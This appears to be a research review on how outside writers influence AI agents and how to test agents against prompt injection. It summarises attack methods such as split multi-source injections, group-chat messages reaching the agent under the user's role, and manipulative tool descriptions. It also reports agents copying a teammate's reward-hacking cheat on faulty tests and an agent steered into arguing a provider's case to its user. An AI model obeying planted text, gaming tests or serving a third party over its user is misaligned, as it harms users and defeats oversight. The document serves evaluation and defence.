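On language tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol followed an unrelated goal in 0.4% of cases and a request for a plausible wrong answer in 33.0%. The rates were 3.2% and 36.7% for a model Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

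These attacks still use instructions, so the rates don't measure the influence of facts alone. The attack generator also saw a correct answer, which few real attackers would have. It chose errors that were easy to slip in, many of which would be useless to a criminal. But the results suggest that models partly rely on how far a request strays from the task. Someone who controls the planning notes could also leave out the instruction and just write that the workshop starts at 11, and a defence against instructions would not help.

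### Options, order and praise

Whoever runs a marketplace can influence which offers reach an agent first. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents order meals and hire contractors, the agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. A restaurant could gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its prices. The total benefit to customers also fell when agents received 100 search results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

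However, a seller can't count on one position being best for every model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that three models all favoured the top row of a product page but preferred different columns. Telling a model to ignore position made little difference.

The evidence on the order of documents is mixed. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that nearly all the tested models adopted a wrong answer more often when the document supporting that answer came first. Usman found no clear effect from reordering the same posts. One explanation is that order matters most when an agent has little else to base its choice on. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tool descriptions. When the descriptions were identical, the first tool's share was 72 points higher than the second's.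 For the smaller model, this gap disappeared when one of the tools didn't cover the region or language the user needed.

Wang also added praise, such as "world-class", to one description in each pair. Four kinds of praise together raised the tool's share by about 43 points, and a checkable specification worked no better than a single superlative. Praise never led a model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small for the job, such as 5 MB for a 300 MB file, the smaller model chose it 51% of the time with praise and 16% without. Stronger models may well resist this. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly responded to fake awards or invented reviews.

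### An agent that argues the provider's case

A company knows its product but usually not the customer, while a personal agent may know both. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested whether a provider could use the agent's knowledge of the user without seeing it. GPT-5 helped simulated users choose among three candidates, and the provider could change only the text attached to its own candidate. This text told the agent to focus on that candidate, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. It contained no private information and left the facts about the candidates unchanged.

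The researchers ran 144 cases per condition in three agent environments, with six models simulating the user. On average, the share of cases in which the user authorised the provider's candidate rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in the first environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in the second and from 27.0% to 60.6% in the third.

The personal connection mattered most. In the first environment, with GPT-5 playing both roles, directing attention to the candidate led to authorisation in 43.8% of cases. Adding the connection to the user raised this to 79.9%, while adding only offers of help lowered it to 34.0%. The researchers also replayed some of the agent's proposals to the simulated user. A much longer proposal with no personal connection was accepted 60.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for a shorter one that correctly matched the candidate to the user's needs.

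Another test used conversations of up to five exchanges in which the provider wanted the user to do something, such as take on an unpaid responsibility. Full approvals rose from 2 to 6 out of 25, and the share of conversations in which the agent supported the provider's goal at some point rose from 32% to 92%.

The provider's text contained instructions, and an agent that ignored them might have resisted. The experiment doesn't show how much influence would have remained in that case. The users were also simulated, and in the main test the provider's candidate always met their core requirements. Still, the user made the final decision every time, and the agent's reasons could all have been true. Asking the user to confirm is weak protection when the agent has already written a persuasive, personal case for saying yes.

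### Copying other agents

Agents that work in teams often read each other's work and can pick up bad habits from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to satisfy that test and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

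Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The teammates' code contained no instructions to other agents, but when the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The "accepted" label explains part of this. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but 68% did when they also read that an audit had reversed the decision. Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test, so agents may have been copying a method as well as taking the label as permission.

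Most of the experiments used one small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also mostly failed to spread through notes. Of the fresh agents given only the notes of a predecessor that had seen a cheat, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the predecessor had not seen one.

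Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests. Warnings also work better before the system has accepted a cheat. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

### Measuring influence by substitution

A developer can measure a writer's influence by replacing the writer's text with a neutral version, keeping everything else the same, and calculating the fraction of the agent's decisions that change.

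Suppose the office assistant chooses a hotel for 20 trips. The developer replaces one hotel's description with a plain list of the same facts, and the choice changes for 8 trips (40%). Models are partly random, so the developer also runs the neutral version twice and finds that 3 choices (15%) differ between the two runs. So the description accounts for roughly 25 percentage points. If 7 of the 8 changes favoured that hotel, the developer has good reason to suspect the wording.

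The choice of neutral text determines what the test measures. A version that keeps the facts but drops the praise measures the effect of wording, and one with an average price measures the effect of the price. To measure the effect of an example, the developer could replace a teammate's cheat with honest code.

Usman used a similar method, but with two opposing sets of five documents instead of one neutral text. The results predicted how models would respond to 45 other documents, with a rank correlation of 0.855 across 18 combinations of model and decision. The short test flagged 9 of the 13 combinations with a substantial effect and raised no false alarms. It missed the other four, so a low score doesn't show that an agent is safe.

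### A limit in bits

Substitution measures the effect of a particular text, but a developer can sometimes also calculate a limit on the effect of any text. Suppose the software lets a writer's text affect a decision only through one field with k possible values. If everything else stays the same, the writer can produce at most k different outcomes (or, if the model is partly random, k different probability distributions over outcomes). The text therefore conveys at most log₂ k bits of information to the decision.

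A yes-or-no field carries at most one bit. A hotel entry with eight price bands and a choice between "refundable" and "non-refundable" has 16 possible values, which is four bits. If the hotel can also leave the entry blank, there are 17. The bits add up over time, so a sender who answers a yes-or-no question in each of ten emails can convey up to ten bits.

The bound applies only if the text can't affect the decision in any other way, so it depends on software enforcing field ownership or label checks. It also doesn't measure harm, since a yes-or-no approval carries only one bit but can release a confidential file.

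### When is influence improper?

A high influence score doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If a hotel halves its price, a good assistant should be more likely to book it, and the substitution test would record this as strong influence. The developer needs another way to tell good reasons from manipulation.

One possible test is whether the text is true. This rules out a false price but allows the one-sided posts, the irrelevant reviews, and advertising that changes what an agent buys. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product 63.3% of the time under truthful sponsored placement, down from 100%. Moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60.

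Those slots carried a "sponsored" label, so disclosure was not enough either, though it sometimes helps. In an exploratory test by Wang, such a label reduced the advantage of sales language by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. But when Usman warned models that an untrusted ranking system might have overrepresented one view, the warning had no reliable effect.

A better test is whether the user would accept the influence, given what they wanted before the agent read the text. The timing matters because the simulated users in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* readily approved candidates after the agent had made the provider's case. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) puts the standard in the user's standing instructions, which tell the agent to take the cheapest option that meets the requirements. Under those instructions, sponsored labels had little effect on 17 open models. The clear instruction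 may partly explain this, although the labels and products also differed from those in *CAVEAT*.

This test is less useful if the user has only asked for "somewhere nice". Such requests are also harder for agents. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), a small model chose correctly 87.2% of the time when it could match a requirement against a specification, and 69.0% when it had to weigh evidence. When a request is vague, the agent could at least tell the user whose description it relied on.

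### Independent sources and capped weights

A second source can correct a misleading one. In *MisleadQA* (2026), models chose a tempting wrong answer 29% of the time when they had only a passage that didn't apply to the question. When they also had a correct passage, they answered correctly 98.8% of the time. However, the misleading passage did not contradict the correct one, which would be a harder case. The sources also have to be independent, unlike two travel sites that copy the same press release.

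Developers can also remove material that shouldn't affect the decision. When Wang replaced prose descriptions with structured fields and no sales text, the smaller model chose a tool with a large enough limit 88% of the time, up from 49%. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu suggest extracting the relevant facts, with a record of their sources, and passing them to a separate model call that makes the decision. They haven't tested this, and the extraction step could omit or distort something important. Filtering alone may not achieve much. In Liu's tests, neither removing promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields nor adding a checklist to the prompt raised success by more than 9 points.

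Another remedy is to cap each writer's weight. Suppose software scores each hotel from 0 to 10 as a weighted average of several sources, and no writer may have more than 20% of the weight. One writer can then move a hotel's score by at most 2 points. A writer who contributes to two hotels' scores could raise one by 2 and lower the other by 2, so no single writer can overturn a lead of more than 4 points.

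The software should calculate the average, because models don't weigh sources evenly. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, agents chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time.

A cap on each writer's influence depends on the software correctly identifying who is writing. With a 20% limit, someone with five fake accounts could control the entire score. A cap is also unsuitable for facts that only one party can settle. A hotel sets its own cancellation policy, so averaging its answer with the recollections of four former guests would make the assistant less accurate.

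## How should an agent be tested against all its writers?

A developer who has listed an agent's writers and limited what each can change still has to check that the limits hold. The usual way is to attack the agent in a test environment and count how often the attacks succeed. The count depends on who the simulated attacker is and where their text enters the context, and most public tests cover only a few of the possibilities.

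### The five parts of a test case

A test case specifies:

- a writer, such as a stranger, a tool vendor, or a thief using a colleague's account
- a surface, such as email or a tool's description
- a technique, meaning how the text presents its request (for instance, as something a manager has already approved)
- a goal, meaning what the attacker wants the agent to do
- a user task, meaning what the agent is working on when it reads the text

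For the office assistant, one test case might be a hotel owner who puts a false claim of approval in a room description to get the company's invoices while the office manager is booking a trip. The writer and the surface need separate entries because many people can write to the same surface. An inbox, for example, holds mail from strangers and colleagues, and an agent may well trust one group more than the other.

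The number of test cases grows quickly. The harnesses that Li and colleagues examined had about 24 context sources on average. Testing an agent with 24 sources using 12 techniques and 5 goals takes 24 × 12 × 5 = 1,440 cases for each user task. With 20 tasks there are 28,800 cases, before the developer repeats any.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) combined seven surfaces, 12 techniques and five goals into 420 possible cases, of which 169 could be carried out. Some combinations make no sense, such as hiding program code in a chat message that nothing will run.

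They also give a useful definition of success:

Success = A × M

A is 1 if the attacker's text affected the run, and M is 1 if the attacker's goal was achieved; otherwise each is 0. Both are necessary because an agent can delete a file or email the wrong person through an ordinary mistake. Running the same task without the attack is one way to check A. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran their tasks both ways in *INFUSE*, which also shows how much of the user's work the agent can do without interference.

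### The same attack in two places

Much of the evidence on defences, including the tests of FIDES, CaMeL and Agent-Sentry, comes from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates four settings (banking, travel, Slack and general office work) and pairs legitimate user tasks with attackers' goals. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did the user's task, the attacker's, or both. This was a clear improvement on InjecAgent, which tested single simulated tool calls. But AgentDojo plants its attacks in tool outputs, so a model's score doesn't cover attacks that arrive any other way.

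Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested whether the ranking of models would stay the same on another surface. They added an attacker-controlled tool to AgentDojo and put the same attack text in either the tool's output or its description, keeping everything else the same. They ran 13 models on all four settings, for a total of 6,830 attempts.

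The ranking did not hold up well. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order, so the model that looked safer on one surface looked less safe on the other. Three models show how large the differences can be:

| Model | Attack in the tool's output | Attack in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

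GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks in tool outputs. Anyone who had tested only that surface would have had good reason to call it secure.

For most models, though, the rate on tool outputs was close to the rate on the model's worse surface. The median difference was only 1.4 percentage points. The average was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Two models with nearly equal scores can also swap ranks by chance, so 44.9% probably overstates how many of the reversals matter. The study therefore doesn't show that every model has a hidden weakness, but a low score on one surface is poor evidence about another.

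Defences had the same problem. Sakib and colleagues tried three of them on three models in the banking setting:

| Defence | Attack success, output | Attack success, description | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking outside text with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering the available tools | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

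Repeating the request nearly halved the success of attacks in tool outputs but had no effect on attacks in tool descriptions. The filter stopped every attack by withholding tools from the model, but this also kept the model from doing most of its work.

Using identical text isolates the effect of the surface, but a real attacker would adapt the text to each surface. MCPTox had found that texts written for tool results work differently in descriptions. Keeping the text constant therefore helps a developer learn why an agent fails, but measuring how often it could fail requires the best text for each surface. The experiment also kept the writer the same, since whoever controls a tool controls both its output and its description. In practice, many more people can get text into a tool's output, such as the hotel owners listed on a booking service.

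### A group chat that outranked email

In LivePI, the difference between surfaces came from the harness. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a rented server with working email, chat and web access, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. All the accounts were their own. The table shows results for three of the five models they tested:

| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 |
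|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack) | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% | 6% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 34% | 50% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web posts | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 27.2% | 27.8% |

Attacks through group chat worked every time on all five models. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw's code, which gives group members' messages the user role but gives tool outputs a separate role. The attacks worked even from an account that had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately. Changing the harness would probably help more than using a more resistant model, because the model receives a stranger's message under the same label as its user's.

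INFUSE offers more evidence that results depend on the harness. Nguyen and colleagues wrote 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, and 56 attacks. They tested 19 models in a simple harness that runs one typed command at a time. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. They then reran 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in Claude Code or Codex CLI, where only 102 (22.4%) succeeded.

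This comparison favours the two commercial harnesses, which appear to give strong protection. Because models are partly random, some of those attacks would have failed on a second try in the original harness too. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't rerun attacks that had failed the first time, some of which might have worked in the new harness. The experiment does show that a rate measured in one harness can be badly wrong for another.

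### What large benchmarks miss

A benchmark can contain many attacks but test only a few kinds. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine benchmarks in November. One of them, LLMail-Inject, has 208,095 different attack texts from a public competition, but they cover only four scenarios, all involving an email assistant.

Chang and colleagues classify each attack by nine yes-or-no properties:

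- whether the system trusts the source
- whether the attack is split across several inputs
- whether the user can see the text
- whether a person could understand it without decoding it
- whether it applies only under a certain condition
- whether it tries to change the agent's memory or settings
- whether it concerns the same topic as the user's task
- whether it changes the agent's actions or only their content
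- whether it leaves the user's task intact

Each of the 36 pairs of properties can combine in four ways, which gives 144 combinations. The nine benchmarks together miss 19 of them (13%). Most of the gaps involve the rarer kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues found that 15 of the 36 combinations of two rarer kinds (42%) were missing. Most benchmarks concentrate on attacks that are visible, complete in one place, readable, unconditional and limited to the current session.

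A planted instruction may apply only under a certain condition, so the choice of user tasks affects whether a test triggers it. If the instruction applies only when the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, a test in which the user asks for a summary will never trigger it. An attack on memory may have no visible effect until a later session, so the test has to include that session.

To find out whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues had a model rewrite 40 AgentDojo attacks. The new attacks applied only under a condition, concerned the user's own task, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one, which makes them similar to the plausible wrong answers in NTBench. GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted all 40 original attacks, but 7 of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. A developer who tested only the original attacks would have concluded that the model needed no further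 protection.

### Attacks split across several sources

An attacker can split a request across several texts so that none looks harmful alone. In one real case that Chang and colleagues describe, text on a web page led Devin, a coding agent, to make its files available on its own machine and then visit a second page. Text on the second page led it to make those files accessible from the internet. A filter that checked each page separately could have missed the purpose of both.

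The parts can also arrive through different services. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. In one of its attacks, an email adds a task to change an emergency contact, a Slack message adds a task to pay that contact, and a calendar note contains an instruction to work through the list. The payment goes to the attacker, although no message names the attacker as the person to pay. For the office assistant, one person could write all the parts, or a stranger could write one part and rely on a colleague's ordinary request to complete the attack.

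Of the nine benchmarks Chang and colleagues reviewed, only StepJack was designed for attacks like these. Testing every combination of sources is impossible for most agents. With 24 sources, there are 276 possible pairs and 2,024 possible groups of three, and each combination needs its own techniques and goals. It seems sensible to begin with pairs in which one source supplies a value that the other refers to, such as a contact list and a task list. The graph of effective writers helps find these pairs because it shows which people can reach both sources.

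### Covering many cases with fewer tests

A developer can test every source with every technique, and each of those with every goal, in 288 runs, a fifth of the 1,440 needed to test every three-way combination. They test each of the 24 sources once with each of the 12 techniques and rotate through the five goals as they go. If they number the sources and techniques and move to the next goal whenever either number goes up by one, every source and every technique is tested with every goal. Software testers call this pairwise testing. It can miss failures that occur only when a particular source, technique and goal are combined.

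Twelve runs per source are enough to find serious weaknesses but not to show that a source is safe. The developer can then add runs for the sources where an attack succeeded and for those where a successful attack would do the most harm.

Earlier results for the same model can help with this choice. Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's settings to predict which surface would be worse in the fourth, and were right 76.9% of the time. With only 13 models, the true figure could plausibly be from 60% to 92%. Predicting from one company's models to another's did not work, so a developer who changes supplier should run new tests.

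### What an average can hide

Suppose a developer runs 100 attacks on each of seven surfaces, and seven of the 700 succeed, all through the shared folder. The average success rate is 1%, but the rate for the shared folder is 7%, and an attacker with access to the folder has no reason to use any other surface.

The average also depends on how many cases each surface has. In LivePI, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 of 169 cases, or 10.7%. It failed in all 15 group-chat cases, but email, documents and web posts had 50 cases each. If each of the seven surfaces counted equally, the average would be about 50%. Both figures are correct, but neither is much use to an agent's owner unless the agent's writers attack in the same proportions, and an attacker will normally choose the surface that works.

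A surface with no successful attacks still isn't necessarily safe. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

So a developer who sees no successes in 60 attempts can say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 5%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts:

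| Attempts, none successful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The developer would need about 7,200 attempts in total, with no successes, to show that the rate is below 1% for each of 24 sources. Small samples also leave high success rates uncertain. All four repository attacks in LivePI succeeded on GPT-5.3-Codex, but that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 47%. Zhao and colleagues rightly treat it as a warning of severe failures, not as an estimate of the rate.

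The arithmetic holds only if the attempts are a fair sample of what attackers would try. Sixty runs of one text mostly measure how well that text works, so sixty different texts are better evidence, though they still represent only the kinds of attack the developer thought of.

Reporting the worst source beside the average solves the first problem but creates a smaller one, because the worst result among many sources is partly bad luck. Suppose each of the 24 sources has a true attack success rate of 2% and the developer makes 60 attempts on each. There is a 95% chance that at least one source will have three or more successes, a measured rate of 5% or higher. About seven of the others will have none. Before redesigning anything, the developer should repeat the test on the worst source with new attack texts and report both results.

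### Was the attack successful, and did the agent do its job?

An agent's final reply doesn't reliably show whether an attack worked. Chen and colleagues found that agents on two popular frameworks, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK, often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. A grader that read only the reply would count this as resistance. It's safer to check what the agent changed, as DTap does by inspecting the simulated accounts. LivePI also checked sent emails, payment records and security settings.

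Many tests use another language model as a judge, at least for cases that a program can't easily check. Nguyen and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o mini, with human reviewers. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models from different companies reached 0.92. The scoring method can change the measured success rate a good deal. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.2% with the single judge and 11.4% with automatic checks for concrete signs of an attack.

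That 3.2% was the lowest rate in the study, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that it doesn't show robustness. They had set a spending limit for each run, and many of this model's runs ended early. An agent that stops early has less time to do harm, and one that does nothing would have a perfect security score. Every attack success rate should therefore be reported with task completion rates, both with and without attacks.

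A high completion rate does not show that attacks failed, because an agent can complete the user's task and also follow a planted instruction. In INFUSE, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in 26.3% of them. GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as one more step in the task, so a user who checked only whether the work was finished would not have noticed the attack.

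The completion rate is also the best way to compare defences that stop about the same number of attacks. On the 40 rewritten cases from Chang and colleagues:

| Defence, with GPT-5.6 Luna | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 1 of 40 | 27.5% |
| DeBERTa (a small text classifier) | 3 of 40 | 40% |
| PromptArmor (a model that removes planted instructions) | 3 of 40 | 90% |

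The difference between one and three successful attacks could easily be chance, but the difference between 27.5% and 90% is far too large to be. On this evidence most developers would choose PromptArmor. But CaMeL's restrictions don't depend on a model recognising an attack, which should matter more against an attacker who has studied the defence.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks nearly always makes a defence look better than it is. The developers can read the attacks while they work, and eventually the defence blocks them because they are familiar to the developers. LivePI's own defence, for example, combines a filter with rules for tool calls, and it stopped every attack in the benchmark. But Zhao and colleagues had tailored seven of its rules to resources in their test environment, such as the wallet, and they say the result is not a general safety claim.

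In an adaptive test, the attacker, who may be a person or a program, knows the defence and can try again after each failure. Such tests are standard in other areas of computer security, and their results for language models have been discouraging. Sakib and colleagues cite several studies of this kind, including *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr and colleagues, in which stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection. Google's automated attacks also made Gemini's baseline defences ineffective, according to The Hacker News (2025).

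If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. A single success rate doesn't show how many attempts the attacker made, so a developer could report the rate after one, ten and 100 attempts.

The right number of attack attempts to test depends on the writer, and using the same number for everyone would exaggerate some threats and understate others. A tool vendor can buy access to the same model and rewrite a description hundreds of times before anyone installs the tool. A stranger can send several emails but may never learn what the agent did with them. A commenter on a public project can often see the agent's reply and adjust. An editor of a small shared folder risks being noticed by colleagues.

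DTap automates part of this work. Its attacking program chooses the text and where to put it, tries the attack, and revises it based on the judge's report. Attacks on tools and skills worked more often than attacks placed in the agent's surroundings, such as messages and documents. Among those surroundings, communication services like Gmail and WhatsApp were more vulnerable than payment and shopping sites. Claude Code, the most resistant agent framework, still failed in about a quarter of the tests. However, Chen and colleagues developed the attacks in their published benchmark against a stand-in agent and did not adapt them to each agent they later tested, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

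### A results table for the office assistant

The results are most useful if they are reported separately for each writer on the list. The table below uses invented numbers. It assumes 60 varied attacks for each writer and an assistant that completes 95% of its tasks when nobody attacks it.

| Writer | Surface | Successful attacks | Highest plausible rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
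| Stranger | Email | 1 of 60 | 7.7% | 90% |
| Folder editor | Shared document | 0 of 60 | 4.9% | 93% |
| Web publisher | Search result | 0 of 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| Web publisher | Note saved in memory | 0 of 60 | 4.9% | 95% |
| Booking vendor | Tool description | 6 of 60 | 18.8% | 85% |
| Hotel owner | Booking result | 1 of 60 | 7.7% | 60% |

The average attack success rate is 2.2%, and the highest is 10%, for the booking vendor. The company could deal with this by reviewing the vendor's descriptions and keeping the approved version. In the hotel owner's row, hardly any attacks succeeded, but the assistant failed to finish 40% of its tasks, so any hotel could stop the company from booking with a competitor. A report that gave only the attack success rate would not show this problem.

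The web publisher has two rows because their text can reach the assistant directly or through its memory. Each row should also state the version of the model and harness, the number of attempts allowed per attack, and how the developer judged success.

### What the AI companies report

AI companies publish some of their own pre-release test results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers attacks by outside testers and robustness in coding, computer use and browser use. It describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model up to then on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, which an email sender could exploit without planting an obvious command. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November.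 Its card also has a section on prompt injection in agents, which Mowshowitz (2026) includes in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic's three surfaces are kinds of work an agent does, and each involves several kinds of writer. A browser agent may read a journalist's article, a stranger's comment and the user's own webmail. The September card has no separate heading for email senders, editors of shared files, members of a group chat, vendors who write tool descriptions, people who write skills, other agents or the agent's own memory. Tests under the existing headings may include some of these people, as a coding test could easily involve a contributor to a repository. But a customer could not learn from a low rate for coding as a whole how the model responds to a skill's author.

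OpenAI reports attack success rates as averages. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the August update to the GPT-5.6 card gives a rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, wrote those attacks. Indirect attacks, which can arrive through emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses, had average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If those five channels had equal weight, Sol's average could come from a rate of about 19% on one channel and zero on the rest. Luna had the lowest average, yet it was the only model that followed any of the real attacks in the GitHub study.

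The card defines an indirect attack as one in material that reaches the model through a tool. Read literally, this definition excludes tool descriptions and the memory files, skills and project instructions that a harness loads automatically. Those sources are the most likely to arrive in a trusted role. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which applies equally here.

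*Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), Google DeepMind's post about its work on Gemini 2.5, uses the example of an agent that summarises email and can also read documents, calendars and websites. The example covers several important groups of writers, but the model is now old, and the post doesn't show what Google tests today.

Outside researchers have filled some of the gaps in testing. Shaikh and Montaruli, for example, tested a fixed set of attacks that could come from tool vendors. A company that installs tools from vendors it doesn't know should still test its agent with tool descriptions written to attack the model it uses.
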